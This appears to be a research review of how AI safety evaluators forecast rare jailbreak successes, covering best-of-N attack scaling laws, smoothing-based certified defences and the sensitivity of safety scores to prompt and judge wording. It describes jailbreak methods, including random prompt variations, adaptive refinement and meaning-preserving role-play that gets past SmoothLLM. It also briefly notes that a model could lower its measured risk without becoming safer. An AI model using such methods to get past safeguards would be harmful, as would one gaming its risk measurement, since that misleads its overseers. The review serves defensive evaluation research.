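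Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They split a large set of prompts into a small test part and a large remainder, measure the error in predicting the worst results in the remainder from the test part, and train the model to reduce that error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the password much harder to extract. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of about three. But the training set must already contain the rare kinds of prompt, so the approach does not help with kinds that nobody has collected. A model might also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, although they looked for such leaks and found none.

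Evaluators can also avoid extrapolation by searching for rare failures and tracking how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They sample prompts from a fixed distribution, keep the fraction with the most severe results, sample more prompts like those, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth at each of four stages, the final prompts represent an event with a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 answers, they could estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply.

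A tail probability can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by using a language model to convert random numbers into words, and their estimates changed substantially when they used a different model. They therefore present the numbers as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often a failure will happen in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing severe failures, as these methods do, may itself be dangerous for some behaviors.

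### Many random variations of one request

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst of many prompts will be. A related forecast concerns an attacker who repeats the same request with random changes. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random surface changes, such as altered capitalization, to 159 harmful requests and tried up to 10,000 variations of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. It complied with at least one variation for 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and for 78% within 10,000.

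For many models, the attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law in the number of attempts N:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b).

Under this law, −log(ASR) is multiplied by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two success rates above imply a factor of about 0.53 and an exponent b of about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, the success rate would reach 88% after 100,000 attempts and 93% after a million.

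Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, and for GPT-4o the measured curve bent slightly away from the law, toward more successful attacks.

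The power law appears only in the average over requests of unequal difficulty. For a single request, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual requests behave this way.

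Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. After N attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on most of the requests whose chance is well above 1/N and few of those whose chance is well below it. With ten times as many attempts, the attacker succeeds on roughly one more of these groups, which halves the number of requests remaining. The share remaining is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. This share follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, even though no single request does.

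Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if, among very hard requests, the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. This explains an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues. Llama 3 8B failed faster than any power law predicts because the attack had succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average.

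### Whether the exponent is constant

The dispute about the power law is therefore about how many very hard requests there are. Feng, Liu and colleagues (*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, 2026) assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density near zero has the form that Schaeffer and colleagues require, so the share of requests left unbroken follows a power law when the number of attempts is large. To extrapolate from n attempts to N, they multiply the unbroken share by (n/N)^α, where α is the fitted exponent. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000.

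Across twelve combinations of attack, model and automated judge, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive estimate, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It gives no chance of success to a request that failed in all 100 attempts, but many such requests succeed within the next 900.

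Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. In his model, the logarithm of the success probability roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Very hard requests then become scarce faster than in the halving example, so the unbroken share falls more and more steeply. Biroli tested open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of leveling off. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share by about a fifth at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

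Biroli fitted his model to 100 variations of each request and used it to predict the results of 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while those of Feng and colleagues' Beta model were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. Other researchers had reported a switch from a power law to exponential decline, which Biroli attributes to the hardest request in the set. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the average follows that one. In his data, the switch came later when the set contained more requests, which suggests that it reflects the size of the set and not a change in the model's behavior.

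The evidence favors a drifting exponent for these small models, but sometimes this makes little practical difference. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only once fewer than one request in 1,000 was unbroken, which is less than one request in a set of 400. Biroli's absolute numbers also depend heavily on the automated judge. When he checked a sample of this model's answers by hand, only 14% of those flagged by his main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. His predictions still did better than the alternatives when he used the stricter judge.

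If the exponent rises, forecasts from a fixed power law would understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. This fits the underestimates that Hughes and colleagues reported for the least resistant models. For a tenfold extrapolation, either method is accurate enough for most decisions. For a hundredfold or more, a developer should prefer the method that lets the exponent change, or report forecasts from both.

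Both approaches assume that each attempt is a new one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that 100 attempts in one of their own experiments were a single attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varied. They recommend reporting what share of the responses are distinct. When Hughes and colleagues made 500 attempts per request on three leading models, random changes to the text produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as resampling answers to the unchanged request. A report of no failures in 10,000 attempts therefore means little without a description of how the attempts differed.

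### Attackers who learn from their failures

A developer could satisfy all these conditions and still be wrong about an attacker who uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next. In the worked example, someone drawing prompts at random would need about 2.4 billion to find one that works half the time. Suppose instead that an attacker can tell which of 100 prompts came closest to working, writes 100 variations of it, and repeats this with the best variation. If every round reduces the best prompt's −log p by a third, its success rate passes 50% after eight rounds and 900 prompts. The forecast of 2.4 billion would be correct only for prompts drawn at random.

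Even without such feedback, a change of technique can make a forecast obsolete. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random variations with another published jailbreak technique, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A curve fitted to random variations alone would not have predicted this drop, because it describes only one way of producing prompts.

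Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they study only attackers who do not adapt, and Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as prompts change. This would help if users drift gradually toward riskier requests, since the highest probabilities would climb before a serious failure. But it would give little warning of an attacker who develops a prompt on another model and uses it on the deployed model only once it works.

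## The view that stability near tested inputs can be proved or built in

On a fifth view, developers can sometimes prove from a model's design that it behaves similarly on similar inputs, instead of assuming it. They can also sometimes build this stability in by making the system average its outputs over many altered copies of each input. Either method would support a worst-case claim, which testing alone cannot. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can defeat a forecast based on random prompts, but not a proof that covers every input in a neighborhood. How useful the claim is depends on the size of the neighborhood and on which system the proof covers.

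### A continuity theorem for transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly update their representation of each token by averaging in information from other tokens. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that a broad class of transformers satisfies a form of the smoothness assumption. For every tolerance ε above zero, there is a fraction δ above zero such that if two prompts have the same length and last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities for them differ by at most ε. The fraction δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the prompts or their length.

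The main condition is that the positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt, stay within fixed limits however long the prompt gets. The widely used sinusoidal and rotary encodings meet this condition.

The proof depends on how a transformer averages. To process the last token, it takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. Since every quantity involved is bounded, each weight lies between some smallest value c and some largest value C before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a share δ of the tokens changes, those tokens make up at most

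δC / (δC + (1 − δ)c)

of the average. Suppose C is 100 times c. Changing one token in 10,000 then affects at most 1% of the average, but changing one in 100 can affect half of it. Pasten and colleagues show that the effect stays under control through all the layers, even though a changed token near the start of a prompt can strongly affect the next few tokens.

To test the theorem, they asked several models to continue a sequence of 190 zeros, then changed randomly chosen zeros to ones, but never the last one. When they changed one symbol, every model's prediction stayed the same across all 100 altered sequences. When they changed nine, nearly all the models still predicted zero every time. Changes near the end had the most effect. A long run of zeros is an easy test because the right continuation is obvious, and a request that a model only just refuses would be a harder one.

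Stability can also be a failure. In another experiment, the researchers introduced a syntax error into each of 100 Python functions by changing one token. They asked models whether each version would compile, so a good model should have changed its answer. Llama 3 8B did so for 21% of the functions, and phi-4 for none. These models may simply be bad at finding syntax errors, but the theorem implies that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose a model confidently continues a long run of zeros with another zero. Changing every thousandth zero to a one alters only 0.1% of the sequence. If δ is larger than that for a small enough ε, the model will also predict zero where the next digit should be one. The equivalent for safety would be a long document in which one altered word makes an acceptable request harmful.

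### What the theorem leaves out

Pasten and colleagues give no value for δ, and it could be extremely small. Transformers usually calculate the weights as exponentials of scores. If the scores can range from −10 to 10, C is about 485 million times c, and under the bound above, a single changed token could dominate the average in any prompt of realistic length. Weights are rarely that extreme in practice, but a guarantee has to cover the cases where they are.

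Two different prompts of n tokens differ in at least 1/n of their tokens. The theorem therefore covers no changes to prompts shorter than 1/δ tokens, so it is compatible with the large jumps that Angell and colleagues found when they reworded short requests.

Many jailbreaks add text, often more than the original request contained. The theorem compares prompts of equal length, position by position, so an added role-play scenario counts as a large change. Even one word inserted at the start shifts every later token and can make nearly every position differ.

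The theorem also covers only the next token, and small differences can compound over a long answer. Suppose a change to the prompt makes the model choose a different token 0.1% of the time at each step. The chance that the answer changes somewhere is 39% over 500 tokens and over 99% over 5,000. One different token near the start can change everything after it. The theorem does cover a fixed number of steps of written reasoning, but not reasoning that gets longer as the prompt does.

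### Plateaus and jumps from rounding

A computer rounds numbers, so it doesn't calculate the continuous function in the theorem exactly. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied the effect of this rounding by changing, in microscopic steps, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. After each step, they divided the change in the model's final internal representation by the size of the step. For Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, the median of this ratio was exactly zero and the mean was about 3.8 million.

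Most steps were too small to survive rounding, so the output stayed constant for long stretches. Occasionally a step crossed a rounding threshold and the output jumped. The output never drifted more than about 0.0001 from its starting point, but a jump of 0.0001 divided by a step of 10⁻¹¹ gives a ratio of ten million. An evaluator who estimated K, the constant in the Lipschitz condition, from such ratios would conclude that the model was extremely unstable, although its preference for the most probable token had barely changed.

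Rounding can change which token a model ranks first when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and tested a grid of points around it, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Neighboring points led to different top tokens about 16% of the time. Rounding varies between computers, so the same prompt can get different answers on different hardware, which can make an evaluation hard to reproduce. Rounding does not make the model sensitive to wording, because replacing a word changes the internal numbers by far more than the grid spacing.

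Averaging can separate the sensitivity a model has learned from the sensitivity caused by rounding errors. In one direction, a single measurement of the model's sensitivity was above 900, although the calculated maximum was 615. Averaging 100 measurements with a little random noise canceled most of the rounding error, leaving a learned sensitivity of about 600. The adversarial images of 2013 relied on learned sensitivity too, since they also fooled networks trained on different data, which rounding errors would not do.

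At larger scales, language models can respond gradually to changes that have no counterpart in ordinary text. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, asked Llama 3 to count the fruits mentioned in a sentence that contained the word "apple" four times. As they reduced the weight of those four tokens in the model's averaging, its most probable answer fell from four to three, then two, then one. The probabilities changed continuously, but a person would still count four apples. So a model can be smooth under a measure of distance that doesn't match human judgments of similarity.

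### Building stability in by majority vote

A developer can also add stability to a model that lacks it. In randomized smoothing, a system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this label cannot change within a certain distance of the image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies gets the winning label, with p above one half, the distance is at least

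R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ, as in the half-space formula.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat." Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. No change to the image with a total length below 0.64 can alter the system's answer. A change of about that length could shift 1,000 pixel values by about 5 each on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

The proof uses the worst classifier that would still label 90% of the noisy copies "cat," which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attacker's change. Moving the image 0.4 toward that boundary lowers the share of "cat" votes from 90% to about 68%, and moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%. The share would fall no faster for any other classifier that starts at 90%.

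Random sampling can support this worst-case claim, despite the earlier conclusion that testing cannot establish one, because the claim covers the whole voting system. Two nearby images have heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the votes on them must be similar, however irregular the original classifier is. In effect, the noise fixes the constant in the Lipschitz condition in advance. With σ at 0.5, the share of votes for any label changes by at most about 0.8 times the distance moved.

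The guarantee doesn't cover the original classifier, which could mislabel the unaltered photograph, or switch its answer after a tiny change to one pixel, while the vote remains 90% "cat." A developer who certifies the voting system but deploys the original classifier can't rely on the certificate.

A stable vote can still be wrong, so Cohen and colleagues measured the share of ImageNet photographs that their system labeled correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size. They chose the best noise level for each radius.

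| Radius | Correct, with the radius proven | Correct, with no radius required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Adding more noise can make a larger radius provable, but it also obscures more of the picture. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per photograph, because the researchers estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each one. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Ordinary predictions need fewer copies, but the system abstains when the vote is too close. At the lowest noise level, it abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000.

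### Voting on altered prompts

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to jailbreaks. Their system makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and gives every copy to the language model. An automated judge labels each response as harmful or not, and the system returns a response with the majority label.

Voting makes the more common outcome for a single copy even more likely. If the random changes stop an attack in 80% of copies, a vote among ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time, counting ties as successes for the defense. If they stop it in 20% of copies, the vote stops it 3% of the time.

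The guarantee for SmoothLLM therefore needs an assumption that image smoothing does not. Robey and colleagues assume that an attack consists of a string added to a request, and that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the string change. They use k, the lengths of the prompt and the string, and the number of changed characters to calculate the probability that the vote stops the attack. The calculation is exact, but it assumes that attacks are fragile, which is what a defender would want to establish.

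The assumption roughly held for the attacks that inspired it. Nonsense strings found by automated search had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. With enough copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates below 1%. It only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. The random changes also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

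Even for nonsense strings, the assumption is too strict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that attack success on Llama 2 fell roughly exponentially as they changed more characters, but leveled off above zero. For one kind of random change, the fitted curve was

attack success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They propose the weaker assumption that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. On this curve, six changes are enough for an ε of 5%.

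This makes the guarantee more realistic but also narrower. The curve averages over many attacks, but the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true of each one. An average survival rate of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of the time, so voting stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one attack in 20 always survives, and voting would not stop that one. The estimates of k and ε also come from known attacks, so an attacker could look for strings that withstand random changes. Robey and colleagues tried optimizing strings against an approximation of their defense, but these worked no better than ordinary ones.

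### An audit with attacks that work through meaning

A role-play scenario still means the same thing after a few typos, so SmoothLLM's assumption should fail for such attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested this on six open-weight models with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. It also tested a defense that votes over paraphrases and similar rewrites instead of copies with random character changes.

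| Model | Attack success, no defense | With SmoothLLM | With voting over rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 15.17% | 16.00% |

The attacks succeeded slightly more often with SmoothLLM than without it, but the difference is only 11 successes in 600 conversations and could easily be chance. Four of the models refused everything even without a defense, so no defense could have improved their results. The evidence that SmoothLLM doesn't help therefore comes from two models, one of which did somewhat better with it while the other did worse.

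The result still fits Pratap and colleagues' explanation. Changing characters leaves the meaning of a fluent prompt intact, so nearly every copy still carries the attack, and the vote reproduces what the model would have done anyway. Voting over rewrites has a similar problem, because a faithful paraphrase of a manipulative scenario is still manipulative. Stability helps only if the model usually responds correctly to nearby prompts. If it complies with most versions of a harmful request, voting makes it comply more reliably.

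### Certificates for paraphrases

A certificate that covered every paraphrase of a request would be much more useful than one that covers typos, but it would need a precise definition of a paraphrase. Newer methods replace that definition with something that can be counted or listed. *CluCERT* (2025) targets edits that preserve meaning, such as synonym substitutions, and calculates a certified radius over a filtered version of the input that is meant to keep the core meaning. Such a radius can cover substitutions within a sentence, but not the same request retold as a story.

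*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) guarantees robustness only to a limited number of changed tokens, although it calls its method "Certified Semantic Smoothing." It assumes that the attacker cannot change the tokens that give the prompt its structure. The model judges copies of the prompt with randomly chosen tokens removed, and the majority vote decides. Suppose each copy keeps 10 of 100 content tokens and an attacker has replaced three of the 100. About 73% of the copies then contain none of the replacements, so the attack can change at most 27% of the votes and cannot overturn a majority above about 77%. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, this one does not assume that attacks are fragile. But the model has to judge the request from a tenth of its content, and a paraphrase can easily replace more than three tokens.

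Another approach is to list the paraphrases. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) starts with two lists of edits to a text: edits that preserve its meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and edits that change it, such as adding a negation. It then checks how far each edit moves the text's embedding, a vector that represents the text. If the synonyms move it by at most 0.2 and the negations by at least 0.5, the squares of these bounds differ by 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. A positive difference certifies that the embedding separates the two lists. The certificate does not cover paraphrases missing from the lists, or how a chatbot would respond to the listed ones.

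Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, define the neighborhood inside the model instead. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. They drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest harmfulness score in each box. The final step of these classifiers is a weighted sum, so the lowest score is always at a corner that one can find directly. In all three classifiers they trained, every arrangement of boxes included a point that the classifier would label harmless.

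These points may not correspond to any real text. The worst corner combines the least harmful value on every dimension at once, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points back into prompts. When they described the toxic texts with bell curves instead of boxes, they could certify 90% coverage for the GPT-2-based classifier, 80% for the Llama 3.1 8B-based one and 55% for the BERT-based one, at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. They say that how to define a meaningful and workable neighborhood in token space is an open problem.

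Other certificates do not cover the worst case. Zhou and colleagues certify stability under random changes to formatting and spelling, for single prompts and across a population, and correcting systematic errors let them certify more prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, argue that worst-case verification does not scale to modern language models and that some local failures are inevitable. They offer a programming language in which a developer describes a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it, and calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate. Using it, they found that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenarios with a right turn in the rain. They call this certification, but it supports an average-case claim about the scenarios the developer described, and an attacker can choose others.

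## Whether sensitivity to wording lies in the model or in the scoring

Much of the evidence that language models are sensitive to small changes in their input comes from test scores. A score can change after someone rewords a prompt because the model responded to the new wording, because it sampled a different answer by chance, or because it gave an equally good answer that the scoring method failed to recognize. Only the first of these counts against the smoothness assumption.

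### Large effects from formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of answer options. This moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, but that was an extreme case. Across 53 tasks and several models, with ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points.

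Some of the changes were tiny. In a task with four possible answers, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the colons did more than make the answers random.

Sclar and colleagues also tested smoothness directly. They built sequences of three formats, changing one thing at each step. If accuracy varied smoothly, it should often rise or fall steadily along a sequence. It did so in about 33% of them, the same share as if the formats were in random order. Measurement error may explain part of this. Each accuracy came from 250 questions, so it could be off by several points, and about three quarters of single changes moved accuracy by less than five points. Errors of that size could change the order even if the true accuracies varied smoothly.

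The scoring method clearly affected how sensitive accuracy was to formatting in these experiments. When scoring checked whether the model's reply began with the expected answer, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points. Only 11% did when scoring used the valid option to which the model gave the highest probability.

### The same models with a different scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. They scored the results both by conventional methods and with a judge, a language model that received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of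 0.28 across the templates under conventional scoring. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was about 90%.

The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to each option letter as the next piece of text, without using a written answer. Suppose a model is about to write "The correct answer is B." It might give "The" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.002 and "B" 0.001. The method would then record the answer as A. If a different template led the model to reply with only a letter, the method would record B, and the score would change even though the model's answer had not.

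For multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues changed both the grading and the kind of output being graded, and showed that written answers are steadier than next-token probabilities. On a mathematics benchmark, where both methods graded written answers, a rule-based scorer that could recognize equivalent formulas gave rankings as stable as those from a language-model judge. Careful scoring therefore seems to matter more than using a language model to do it.

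Model rankings also became more stable with the judge, but the improvement was much smaller on hard questions. The table shows how closely the rankings of four open-weight models agreed across templates, where 1 means perfect agreement. The last column comes from a check in which people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Agreement on rankings, conventional scoring | Agreement on rankings, automated judge | Questions with the same grade under all 12 templates |
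|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

When the judge does the scoring, adding three proprietary models raises agreement between templates on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.50 to 0.90. This is probably because most templates rank the proprietary models above the others, so the increase is little evidence of whether the templates can rank models of similar ability.

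### Stable averages, changing answers

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly depended on the template, but it answered seven of the 50 questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. People graded these answers, and the researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so the differences probably arose because the wording changed the model's answers, not because of a rigid scorer or random sampling.

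Both findings can be true because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right under each of two templates but fails on a different ten each time. Its average is 90% under both, although the results on 20 questions differ.

Hua and colleagues regard the human grades as further evidence that templates matter little. That reading is fair for comparing average scores, but less reassuring for safety. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests under every template, but the template determines which 1% it answers, a user who is refused can try another wording.

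Other evidence suggests that such cancellation is common. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) measured how much four models' scores on individual examples varied across templates. On average, 54% of that variability came from how particular templates interacted with particular examples, and on two tasks the share exceeded 70%. A template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. Comparing the templates' average scores would miss most of that variation.

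### Effects that better scoring may not remove

Formatting can also have large effects on newer models. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by 18 points for a Llama model, 24 for a Qwen model and 29 for a Gemma model. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". Its average was 69%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores.

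A scorer that misread unusual replies could have caused part of these drops. But Su and colleagues also examined the models' internals on a look-up task and found that the models gave more weight to the relevant parts of the examples when the separators were better. Naming the separator character in the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy by 14 points. These results suggest that an odd separator can make the examples harder for a model to use, and changing the scorer would not fix that.

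Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, avoided answer scoring altogether. They measured how much the logarithm of the probability of the correct next token, log π, changes between two prompts with the same meaning. If h is the model's internal representation of the first prompt and Δh the difference between the two representations, then for small differences

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖, approximately.

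The first factor on the right is the steepness of log π at h, which acts as a local Lipschitz constant. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas image classifiers draw images of the same class together.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's representations were all scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and some of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. A large upper bound on the difference between probabilities also doesn't show that the difference itself is large. Conventional multiple-choice scoring relies on the same next-token probabilities, so their instability is compatible with Hua and colleagues' finding that written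 answers are steadier.

### Ambiguous requests in five phrasings

Safety evaluations have no answer key, so the relevant test is whether rewording a request turns a safe reply into an unsafe one. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSafeIntent* with 115 dual-use requests, which have both innocent and harmful uses. They wrote each request in five phrasings with the same meaning and collected one answer per phrasing from 20 models. On average, all five answers were safe for 53.24% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21.39%. For the other 25.37%, some answers were safe and others unsafe.

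Two other studies found little effect of rewording. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) asked models to act as managers and choose between an option that met a business goal but harmed people and a harmless one that did worse on the goal. Rewording the goal changed the share of harmless choices by less than half a percentage point for three of four models and by about five points for the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

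Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. For example, a watercolor painting and a dog in a waterproof coat are both out in the rain. They reworded 262 such prompts and compared four models' choices on the original and reworded versions, collecting four answers to each. They found no statistically reliable change in any model's choices.

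The disagreement may arise because rewording matters mainly when a model is close to switching between two responses. Suppose a rewording adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a safe answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. If p was 50%, it rises to 62%, but if it was 99%, it rises only to 99.4%, an increase about one-thirtieth as large.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Uppaal and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and scored helpfulness from 0 to 1, giving unsafe answers zero. For GPT-5.4, the average gap between the best and worst phrasing was 0.27. The gap shrank to 0.08 when they counted only safe answers, so most of the variation came from answers crossing the line between safe and unsafe. In the management scenarios, Gemini chose the harmless option 56% of the time, compared with about 7%, 89% and 96% for the three models that barely changed.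 Gemini's average could mean that it was undecided in each scenario, or that it was certain of the harmless option in 56% of them and certain of the harmful one in the rest.

The dog-and-watercolor experiment fits less well. Three of the four models were often undecided. For 35% to 38% of the original prompts, they gave both choices within four answers to the same wording. If closeness to a boundary were enough to produce a shift, their averages should have moved. Perhaps the rewordings pushed some prompts one way and some the other. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since the 95% confidence interval for one model's change ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10.

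Closeness to a boundary probably explains why some requests are more sensitive to wording than others, but the studies also counted different things. Simhi and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared rates over whole sets of prompts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Uppaal and colleagues counted individual requests with mixed results, so changes in either direction add to the total. The management study also reworded only the goal and left most of the prompt unchanged.

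### Rewording the judge's instructions

An automated judge solved much of the scoring problem for Hua and colleagues, but their judge had the correct answer to compare with. A safety judge must decide whether an answer is harmful, and its decision can depend on the wording of its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests, then had one judge model grade the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

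Some versions called for a claim-by-claim assessment of an answer and others for an assessment of the whole, and some described the judge as an expert. These deliberate differences mattered less than surface wording. DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20 points even among versions that were the same in both respects.

Most of the disagreement concerned copyright. Across the 12 versions, the measured harmful rate varied by 39.6 points on requests for copyrighted material and by at most 5.4 points in any other category, including 4.3 points on chemical and biological requests. Whether a loose paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful depends on the grader's standards, but most people would agree that working instructions for a poison are harmful. A developer could therefore rely on the judge to be consistent much more for weapons than for copyright. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, however,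 and Zhang had no human grades to show which instructions produced the most accurate scores.

The problem also arises outside safety. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a judge's instructions changed its verdicts on a range of tasks, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two models. The judge's verdicts varied more than human annotators' did. Combining verdicts from several versions of the instructions made the results considerably more stable.

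*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divided the uncertainty in an average safety score among its sources, using answers from four models and a panel of three judge models. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% and the wording of the judge's instructions less than 0.5%, which seems to conflict with Zhang's result. But a further 12.4% arose because a given rewording affected some judges differently from others. These effects largely cancel when an evaluator averages over a panel, but not when the evaluator relies on one judge, as Zhang did and as many safety benchmarks do.

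### Mixed results without any sensitivity to wording

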